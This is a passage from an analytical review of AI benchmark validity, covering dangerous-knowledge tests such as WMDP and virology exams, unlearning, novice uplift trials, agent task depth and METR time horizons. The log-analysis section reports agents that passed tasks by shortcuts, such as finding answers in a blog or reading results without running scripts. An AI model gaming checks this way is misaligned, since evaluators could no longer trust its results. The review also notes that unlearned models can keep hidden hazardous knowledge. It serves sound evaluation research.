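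The predictive test estimated each economic benchmark's scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%, a small but statistically clear improvement. A single general score therefore leaves out information that helps predict performance on the economic benchmarks, even though the structural test found that they measure nothing distinct.

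Both results can be true, because a pattern may be too weak to count as a factor in a sample of 96 and still improve predictions slightly. But the gain was no larger for economic benchmarks than for the other eight, so it is not evidence of a special economic ability. Three factors predicted better than the single average with linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

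Four percentage points of extra accuracy may not matter to someone choosing between models. Whether the missing structure matters for validity depends on what makes a score valid.

### Three theories of validity

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations with other constructs and with observations. Freiesleben gives the example of reasoning, which should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Scores that fit this pattern support the claim that a test measures reasoning. Evidence about processing is optional under this theory, but Cronbach and Meehl listed studies of how people work through a test among the useful kinds of evidence. A network could include the prediction that reasoning items get harder with every added step while recall items do not.

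The educational measurement theorist Michael Kane built on Messick's view that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score. Kane asks test users to spell out each inference between a score and a decision, then check the doubtful ones. The claim they want to make determines how much evidence about processing they need. Correlations may be enough to conclude that a model will rank highly on next year's exams, but an evaluator who claims it can work through an unfamiliar problem also has to rule out that it recalled the answers to the familiar ones. Messick went further than Kane's general rule and asked for evidence that test takers actually use the processes described by the theory of the test.

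In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this condition because heat makes mercury expand. Borsboom's group wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". On this account, evidence about processing is central because an evaluator must trace how the attribute produces the answers. If one model recalled the answers and another calculated them, their equal scores would not reflect the same attribute.

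Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's theory suits language models best. Borsboom's condition is hard to meet because nobody knows what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and studies of models' internals have mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Kane's approach avoids that difficulty but, in Freiesleben's view, offers little help in defining "reasoning". Cronbach and Meehl's theory is also easier to apply to AI than to people, because a researcher can easily run one model on dozens of tests, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit that many.

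Freiesleben recommends drawing up the network before writing any items. A designer would list the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and build and check a benchmark for each. The designer would then combine the results into a reasoning score and test whether that score correlates with other abilities as expected. Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, which also supplied Kim and colleagues' ten abilities, and revise it if language models turned out to be organized differently.

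The results of Desai and colleagues are a problem for current benchmarks even under this theory. The human model includes a general factor, so high correlations between knowledge and reasoning are expected. But knowledge and reasoning are also distinct in the model, so two reasoning tests should correlate more with each other than with knowledge tests. They did not. Either the benchmarks are poor measures, or reasoning and knowledge are less distinct in language models than in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, but accepts that a mismatch alone can't show which explanation is right.

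More correlations between unchanged benchmarks would not settle whether they measure one ability or several. Evidence about processing is useful here, even to someone who doubts that models have reasoning as an inner attribute. A researcher could lengthen the reasoning items without adding new facts, or replace well-known facts with obscure ones without adding steps. If the two changes lower the scores of different models, the abilities are distinct and the original benchmarks mixed them. If they always lower the same models' scores equally, the case for a single ability becomes much stronger.

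Freiesleben's objection to Borsboom is persuasive for broad abilities like reasoning, where there may be no single attribute to find. It is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether a model memorized a particular answer. Kane's approach seems the most useful for a decision about one model, because it ties the evidence to what someone plans to do with the score. Freiesleben accepts that the three theories can complement each other, and expects Kane's to become more important as people use benchmark scores for legal and ethical decisions.

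### Models that break the pattern

Even a high correlation across a group of models can give a badly wrong prediction for one of them. Suppose knowledge and calculation scores correlate at 0.95 across 100 models. A developer then produces a model that is one standard deviation above average in knowledge but two below average in calculation. Someone who knew only its knowledge score would expect it to be well above average in calculation too. Adding it to the sample lowers the correlation only to about 0.91, so the leaderboard would still seem to measure a single ability.

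Researchers have already made models somewhat like this. The ablations by Christ and colleagues and the weight edits by Merullo and colleagues damaged models' mathematics much more than some of their other abilities. These were small models altered in a laboratory, but they show that abilities which rise together in ordinary training can be damaged to very different degrees. Similarly, a stroke can take away someone's arithmetic and leave their speech intact.

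Ordinary training can also stop scores from rising together. When Desai and colleagues gave 1,000 WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 666 of them, and they marked each refusal wrong. Its score therefore could not exceed 33.4%, even if it answered every other question correctly. Someone predicting the score from the model's general ability would have expected a much higher one, and using the score to measure the model's knowledge would have led to an underestimate.

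Language models also don't form a stable population to generalize from. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the models in use change quickly. Scores on different benchmarks correlate mostly because developers have improved many abilities at once by training larger models on more text. If a developer filters out one subject or trains intensively on another, there is less reason to expect the scores to rise together. Training on material that resembles the benchmarks is a particular problem because it could raise many scores at once without weakening the correlations.

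An evaluator can look for exceptions by predicting a new model's score on each benchmark from its scores on the others. A large gap between the predicted and actual scores is a good reason to investigate. The gap could come from refusals, missing knowledge, memorized answers or trouble with long calculations, and the evaluator would have to examine individual answers, or the model's internal processing, to tell which. A small gap is reassuring only about the abilities the benchmarks test.

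## What does a score on a dangerous-knowledge test show?

Developers and governments test models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network. WMDP, a widely used public test of such knowledge, ranks ordinary models in much the same order as a general reasoning test does, but an evaluator wants to know what one particular model knows about one subject.

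Researchers have trained models without the relevant biology and tested others without showing them the questions, which provides unusually direct evidence about how models answer WMDP's questions. High scores reflect both knowledge and clues in the answer options, and a model that has the knowledge can still score low. There is only weak evidence that written scores predict what people can do in a laboratory.

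### WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 four-option questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Later studies use 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

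The test measures hazardous knowledge by proxy because publishing questions about actual weapons would spread that knowledge. The designers chose topics that lead up to, are close to or are part of the hazardous ones, and removed anything they considered sensitive. They kept 122 sensitive biology questions private as a check. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after the team tried to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the sensitive ones. However, both sets came from the same writing process, so similar clues in the answer options could also have contributed to the similar scores.

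Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. They don't consider a model with a high score necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. WMDP therefore leaves out, by design, much of what makes a model dangerous.

The three subjects also require different kinds of processing. Most of the biology questions seem to test recall, but 1,090 of the cybersecurity questions, nearly half, involve interpreting low-level code, program functions or captured network traffic. A model usually has to work out the answers from the material in the question. A single WMDP average would combine factual recall with code analysis, which is a good reason to report the subjects separately.

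### Tests of practical laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder than WMDP. The biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it to cover troubleshooting laboratory experiments, excluding explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 release has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. SecureBio's tests on human pathogens (HPCT) and molecular biology (MBCT) use a similar format.

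A harmless equivalent would describe a sourdough loaf that came out dense, list six possible explanations, and ask for all the correct ones. Test takers usually get credit only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With four statements there are 15 ways to select at least one, and with ten there are 1,023, so a blind guess succeeds at most 7% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP.

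This format makes questions harder for reasons that have little to do with virology. If a test taker judges each statement correctly with probability $q$, and the judgements are independent, the probability of getting a question with $n$ statements right is

$$P = q^n$$

Someone who is right about 90% of statements would get 66% of four-statement questions right but 35% of ten-statement ones. The format also magnifies differences in ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites the VCT's original results, in which the best model scored 43.8% and virologists working within their own specialties scored 22.1%. If every question had six statements, those scores would correspond to judging about 87% and 78% of statements correctly, a gap of about 9 percentage points instead of 22.

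The virologists scored low on the VCT but can presumably carry out experiments in their own fields, so a high score can't be necessary for competent laboratory work. A model that doubles their score may have more of the knowledge the test covers without giving better guidance in the laboratory.

### Recall, inference and clues in the options

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks why bakers add salt to dough, and the correct option is "To strengthen the gluten and slow the yeast, which improves texture and flavour." The other three options are short. A model might recall the fact, infer it from what it knows about salt, yeast and fermentation, or choose the longest and most careful option, which it could do without reading the question.

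An option-only shortcut is a way to pick the right answer from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that one such shortcut, always choosing the longest option, scores a surprisingly high 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

They then gave three open models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Memorization is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because its reported training data ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release.

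All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they must have been responding to much the same features of the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. From their figures, the three models' option-only accuracy on those 868 works out at 27% to 34%, fairly close to guessing. A model that wasn't used to choose the questions might do better, because the filter kept every question that at least one of the three got wrong.

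### Answering without the biology

An option-only test shows that a model can answer without seeing the question, but not how much biology it uses to choose. Measuring this requires models that differ in their knowledge of biology and in as little else as possible. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents containing terms associated with hazardous biology. The strong filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, and the weak filter was more lenient in the final phase. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

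This works like an ablation, except that it removes training text rather than parameters. It avoids the problem of shared parameters that complicates Kim and colleagues' benchmark profiles. The scores were:

| Training text | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed questions | The 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
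| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Removing the 405 questions lowered the unfiltered model's score by almost ten points, which cut its lead over random guessing (25%) by about a third.

Filtering the training text lowered accuracy on the 405 questions by 17 to 24 points. Filtering should have had little effect if models chose those answers purely by length and tone, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a third of the model's performance had nothing to do with biology. The strong filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's accuracy above chance on both the 405 questions and the rest. The weak filter removed about a third on the 405 and half on the rest.

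The bread question suggests why. Someone who knows about baking could pick the right option without seeing the question, because it is the only one that is true of bread. Many of the 405 questions probably work similarly, so a model needs to know some biology to spot the true statement but doesn't need to connect it to the question. The robust version is a cleaner test, but the drop in score doesn't measure how much of the original score came from superficial tricks.

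The filtered models also scored about 40% on the full set, far better than guessing, even though they were trained on much less text about hazardous biology. They presumably used general biology knowledge and clues in the answer options.

To remove the chance to compare options, the team also used a cloze version with 1,076 questions. It leaves out questions that make sense only when all the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above" as a choice. The model sees the question alone, and the evaluator computes how likely it would be to write each of the four answers, averaged over the answer's tokens:

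$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the tokens of answer $a$, and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This method is closer to open-ended answering than multiple choice is, but the model still doesn't write its own answer, and an answer can score well just because its wording is common.

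On the cloze version, the filtered models scored at about chance. This fits the idea that they had kept their multiple-choice scores up by comparing options, though weak knowledge might also be harder to detect in the cloze format.

Two other experiments suggest that multiple-choice scores can rise without better knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues altered models' hidden states to make them answer a small set of questions correctly, then tested them on other questions. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores, perhaps because it strengthened general test-taking tricks. They also trained filtered models on biology papers that an AI had rewritten to be wrong, and the scores often went up. Unless the rewritten papers still contained much accurate information, better knowledge can't explain the increase. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that familiarity with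 biological language helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models' scores seems to be mostly a real difference in knowledge. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't explain it, because extra practice on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised scores on the robust questions by only about two points, with or without filtering.

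### What a low score can hide

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's hidden states when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. But when the models were trained further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models' scores quickly rose again, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. The circuit-broken models had evidently kept much of the hazardous knowledge, so their initial low scores did not show that it was gone.

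This is a problem for Li and colleagues' view that a low score probably means missing knowledge. Their own method for removing knowledge lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, well below the roughly 40% scored by the models that had read little about the subject. The comparison is rough because the models and question sets differ. Still, a score close to 25% may mean that the method disrupted the model's ability to answer such questions at all, including its use of clues.

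Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes on half of the questions to predict the right option from the model's hidden states. The probes did only slightly better than guessing on the other half. That is some evidence that the knowledge was gone, but it could also have remained in a form the probes couldn't detect.

These probes are used to look for the answer and don't measure how much processing a question requires. The settling-depth and patching methods used on family stories could in principle be applied to WMDP in open models. It would be natural to compare the sets of 405 and 868 questions, since a model that answers from the options should depend less on information from the question. Any such study would have to keep the answer format fixed, because Song and colleagues found on MMLU that the scoring method can change which layers appear to matter.

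A low score can also understate what a model can do with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract, so they could understand and use the information even though they had not stored it.

### Answer letters and written reasoning

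Whether a model can reason in writing before answering depends on how the evaluator collects the answer. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D immediately after the question. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) did the same with Llama 3 models. A model tested this way has to choose without writing any reasoning.

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters gives an answer even when the model would have refused to write one, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did on WMDP. However, this method requires access to those probabilities, and it may underestimate models that need to write out intermediate steps.

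Dombrowski and colleagues found that accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to about 85% for a 405-billion-parameter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 55% without seeing the questions. To estimate dangerous capability, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied accuracy by the share of harmful requests a model complied with. They call the result "only a proxy measure", and it could be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at WMDP's benign ones.

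Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) instead scores answers that the models wrote, with a limit of 65,536 tokens per response. It covers Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter coding model, and three other open models:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | MBCT | HPCT | VCT, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 41.8% | 39.4% | 27.3% |
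| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 38.5% | 33.2% | 25.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.3% | 73.3% | 47.4% | 48.1% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 64.6% | 32.7% | 31.2% | 23.8% |
| Human experts | – | – | 33.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% |

The models may still have worked in different ways, because a long token limit allows written reasoning but doesn't guarantee it. GPT-OSS-120B ran at its high reasoning level, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder have no such setting. CWM normally gets an instruction to reason before responding, but Meta left that instruction out of the text-only biology and chemistry tests because the model seemed to score higher without it.

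Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B score almost the same on WMDP biology, but GPT-OSS-120B is 13 points ahead on the VCT. Perhaps written reasoning helps more on the VCT's troubleshooting questions than on WMDP's questions. WMDP may also now be too easy to separate the two models, or GPT-OSS-120B may know more about laboratory work. Each VCT score is uncertain by seven or eight points, so the size of the gap is also uncertain.

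Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses both scoring modes. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained to reason at length. For WMDP chemistry, Reflection compared the probabilities of the answer letters right after the word "Answer:". For the biology tests, it used each model's highest reasoning level and allowed about 65,000 tokens. The table also includes World-Class Biology (WCB), in which models write free-form answers to advanced research questions and three other models grade the answers.

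| Test | Questions | How models answer | Human experts | Beam | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | Letter probabilities | – | 62.4% | 78.2% |
| MBCT | 200 | Written, select all that apply | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| VCT, text only | 107 | Written, select all that apply | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% |
| HPCT | 100 | Written, select all that apply | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| WCB | 96 | Written, free-form | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

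Beam came first of 13 models on the pathogen test and tied for third on the VCT, but its chemistry score was near the bottom of the models' range, which started at 58.6%. Reflection describes Beam's WMDP-related capabilities as limited. The chemistry test was the only one of the five in which Beam couldn't reason in writing. Beam may well know less chemistry than its competitors, but we can't tell from this comparison whether its low score reflects a lack of knowledge or a need for written steps.

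Two models can swap ranks depending on whether they have to answer immediately or can write out their reasoning first. Suppose a test has 300 recall questions and 100 inference questions. Model A gets 80% of the recall questions and 40% of the inference questions right either way, for a total of 70%. Model B gets 70% of the recall questions right either way, but its score on the inference questions rises from 40% when it answers immediately to 90% when it writes out its reasoning. Its total rises from 62.5% to 75%, which puts it ahead of Model A. The effect would be small on a test made up almost entirely of recall questions, because written reasoning usually helps little with recall.

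Both companies acknowledge that the scores establish little on their own. Meta warns that its tests don't cover every capability that could help someone in the real world. Reflection notes that the MBCT measures question answering rather than planning or carrying out experiments, and that WMDP chemistry doesn't test whether a model can combine its knowledge in a multi-step task. It adds that its VCT results apply only to the text questions and don't show whether the model would improve a user's laboratory work.

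### From written answers to laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on laboratory work, from a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the steps of producing a virus. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the VCT.

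Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The group with models did better on growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

The low completion rates make this weak evidence that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later combined data from all the tasks, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with access to the models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

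The participants' behaviour suggests some reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Benchmark questions use expert terminology, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognize a bad answer. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes when participants needed specific DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells. Of those with access to the models, 40% never uploaded an image.

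Models help novices much more with written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, while accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The exception was a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. People with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, which the researchers treat as similar. They suggest that, with the paper in hand, participants had to interpret information rather than find it. If so, much of the models' benefit on the other tasks may have come from supplying facts, although one task is too little evidence to be sure.

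Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from written tests and laboratory studies. They conclude that AI currently helps more with digital work than with physical work, but they also cite an opposing analysis, which argues that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than many people think and that recent models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. The laboratory trial can't rule this out for current models, because it ended in August 2025 and the leading models have improved greatly since then.

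A more recent trial by Reflection shows that novices can fail even at writing a plan. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a hazardous virology project, using either Beam or Kimi K3, another open model. Both models score more than twice as high as human experts on the VCT and almost twice as high on the pathogen test. Yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero, and a single participant earned about 85% of all the points in the Kimi K3 group. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material help, but a sample this small can't rule out that a few users would benefit a great deal.

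The relation between written scores and practical results may also depend on who or what does the physical work. Chan and colleagues describe successful gene-editing experiments by junior researchers who had help from an AI system. In another set of experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly, so the work did not require a novice to pipette steadily.

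## Do longer agent tasks demand more of a model, or only take longer?

A model that answers every written question correctly may still be unable to carry out a long piece of work. Evaluators therefore increasingly give models a task and tools, such as a computer terminal, and check the result. A model working this way is called an agent. In each turn, it issues commands, reads the output and decides what to do next.

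A longer task is not necessarily more demanding. Posting ten letters takes longer than posting one but requires no extra skill. In a treasure hunt with ten clues, by contrast, nobody can look for the fifth clue before solving the fourth. Success rates can fall with length in both cases, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

Longer tasks tend to be harder for models, but length alone is a poor explanation of why. In terminal tasks, difficulty seems to depend more on how often the agent has to read a result before it can choose its next step.

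### Work and depth

In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe the length of a terminal task with two terms from parallel computing. Work is the smallest number of command lines that would complete the task if the agent already knew everything about the computer. Depth is the number of turns that must happen one after another, because the agent can't choose its next commands until it has read the output of the previous ones.

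Suppose an agent has to create ten user accounts. It can send all ten commands at once, so the work is ten and the depth is one. Now suppose it has to start an old database with three unfamiliar faults, each of which appears only after the agent has fixed the one before. The work is four lines: three repairs and a start command. The depth is also four, because the agent needs one turn to discover the first fault and another after each repair.

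Formally, the depth of a task is

$$D^* = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}}\ n_\pi(e)$$

where $\pi$ is a strategy for choosing commands, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of starting conditions that the instructions leave open, and $n_\pi(e)$ is the number of turns the strategy needs under condition $e$. Depth is therefore the fewest turns that are enough in the worst case. If the agent can list the possible faults in advance and write a script that tests for each, those faults add no depth.

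Nobody can compute this minimum directly, so Huang and colleagues estimated it with turn limits. They gave two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, told the models the limit, and stopped them when they reached it. A task's estimated depth is the smallest limit at which either model passed. Its estimated work is the number of lines in the reference solution.

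### Many turns, little depth

The team applied this method to 734 tasks from six datasets, four of which language models had generated. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could solve 296 of the tasks in those four, and 94% of the tasks it could solve had a depth of three or less. A model often passed by issuing every command in its first turn, without reading any output. The number of turns a model takes when it has no limit can therefore be a very misleading measure of a task's depth. Of 170 tasks that took DeepSeek between 6 and 10 turns, 96 had a depth of one.

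For the two datasets that people had written or reviewed, Huang and colleagues compared depth with the published pass rates of other models. After controlling for work, they found that deeper tasks had lower pass rates, with a rank correlation of −0.31 across 105 tasks and −0.49 across the 37 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. When they controlled for depth instead, the number of turns had almost no relation to pass rates (+0.06, 95% interval −0.18 to +0.26).

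Tasks high in both work and depth had clearly lower pass rates than the rest, while tasks high in only one were no harder than tasks low in both.

Part of the correlation between depth and difficulty may come from the method. If a model passes a task only half the time, it will sometimes fail under a low turn limit by chance, which raises the task's estimated depth even if one turn is enough. The method also can't estimate depth for tasks that neither model passes. DeepSeek failed more than half of the 610 generated tasks, and the deepest ones could be among those failures.

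Not every extra turn involves a difficult decision. In the 11 human-made tasks with a depth of five or more, the agents used some turns to recover from misleading defaults and outdated commands, and others to wait for slow programs and read long outputs. Depth also depends on the model, because one that already has information about a program's quirks can predict faults that another has to discover. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the estimated depth of a quarter of the existing tasks the team tried it on.

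Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks, most with six segments that build on each other. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 47% of its attempts, and the worst, GLM-5.3-Flash, passed 17%. Their pass rates on a typical segment were much closer, at 88% and 74%. Multiplying those rates over six segments gives about 46% and 16%, so small differences in reliability are enough to explain the gap without a separate ability to handle long tasks.

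### Task depth is not processing depth

Settling depth and effective depth concern the layers a model uses within one forward pass. Task depth is the number of exchanges between an agent and a computer, and a single exchange can involve thousands of forward passes.

The number of turns an agent task takes can be unrelated to how much serial computation the problem requires. Suppose a file lists a thousand moves of five shuffled cups, and the agent has to find where the cups end up. This problem is inherently serial, but an agent with a terminal can write a short program that reads the file and follows the moves, so the task has a depth of one turn. Conversely, reading a colleague's note and doing what it asks takes at least two turns, even if both are trivial for the model.

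A result about task depth is evidence about what the task requires the agent to find out, so it can't settle whether harder questions use more layers. What the agent has to find out is closer to what most agent benchmarks are supposed to measure.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take skilled people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates this time for each task and then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from it:

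$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes in minutes, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 0.8, the horizon is 32 minutes. The same agent would have an 83% chance on an 8-minute task and a 17% chance on a task of just over two hours.

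A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is how long a skilled person would take on tasks where the model succeeds about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The model's own speed plays no part in the calculation, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours.

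The time a task takes humans is a reasonable measure of its difficulty for models overall, but not at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed an earlier METR suite of 228 software tasks, using a version of item response theory that allows a curved relation between human time and difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

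Factors other than length also do much to decide whether an agent succeeds on a particular task. If an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, and repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of agent-task pairs would have produced all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% did. A 50% horizon therefore often reflects fairly reliable success on some tasks and fairly reliable failure on others of the same length, more than an even chance on each. The failures could come from a missing fact, a weak skill or a problem with the tools, and the horizon doesn't distinguish between these causes.

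The researchers also estimated each system's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the researchers' own improved horizons did. The researchers suggest that METR's curve may estimate this general ability rather than a time horizon in the strict sense. The curve would still be useful for tracking progress, but its units of minutes and hours would mean less than they seem to.

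The time a task takes humans may predict AI success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier research that found only a weak relation between the two in video understanding and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time also combines the amount of work with its depth. A task might take someone eight hours because it has hundreds of simple parts, which an agent could handle with one script, or because every discovery changes the plan.

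### What has become hard to measure

Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their report that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks with reliable human times. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. For 29% of the suite, METR used an expert's value for the human time because it had no timed successes to average or judged them invalid.

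The resulting uncertainty is large. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the interval was wide because the tasks had become nearly too easy to separate the best models. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

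Another correction has the opposite effect. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much better established than any single horizon. A bias that grows with task length could still change the trend, for example if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

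Some work has no answer that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks with automatic checks are the easiest to train models on and the easiest to score. A horizon based on such tasks may therefore overstate what a model can do on tasks that require judgement. If someone reads the horizon as a measure of general research ability, it has the flaw Messick called construct underrepresentation.

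### Reading the logs

An agent leaves a record of its commands, the computer's replies and usually some written reasoning. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators must examine these logs, because a pass or fail can't show how the agent got there. They collected cases in which a result did not reflect the ability the test was supposed to measure:

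| Result | What happened |
|---|---|
| Passed a cybersecurity challenge | The agent found the answer in an online blog |
| Passed a programming task | The agent looked up a later version of the code in the project's history |
| Passed a test of reproducing research | The agent read the results in a text file and never ran the scripts |
| Failed tasks in HCAST, one of METR's task sets | A scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% |
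| Failed tasks in CORE-Bench, another test of reproducing research | The grader was too strict, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result by 17% |

Making the tasks harder or longer would not necessarily have prevented these errors. A model that looks up an answer can skip the reasoning a task was meant to require, much as a model that has memorized the answer to a multi-step question can simply recall it. A missing tool can make an easy task impossible, and in some benchmarks tool errors accounted for half or more of the failures.

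Kirgis and colleagues also analysed the airline tasks in τ-Bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers. They looked at how often leading agents completed a task on all five attempts, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered this rate by nearly 50%. In the logs, they also found failures that would probably be serious in real use but were not visible in the overall score.

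Logs are useful evidence of construct representation, and evaluators can collect them even when a company doesn't release its model's parameters. The recorded commands are more reliable than the written reasoning because they show what the agent did. A log can show that an agent never opened the answer file, but it can't rule out that the agent remembered the answer from training. Kirgis and colleagues accept that log analysis is imperfect and insufficient by itself.

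### Breaking into a simulated company

Sometimes the whole task is so close to the capability being measured that evaluators can learn a lot from the outcome alone. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers its hardest range so far, a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in.

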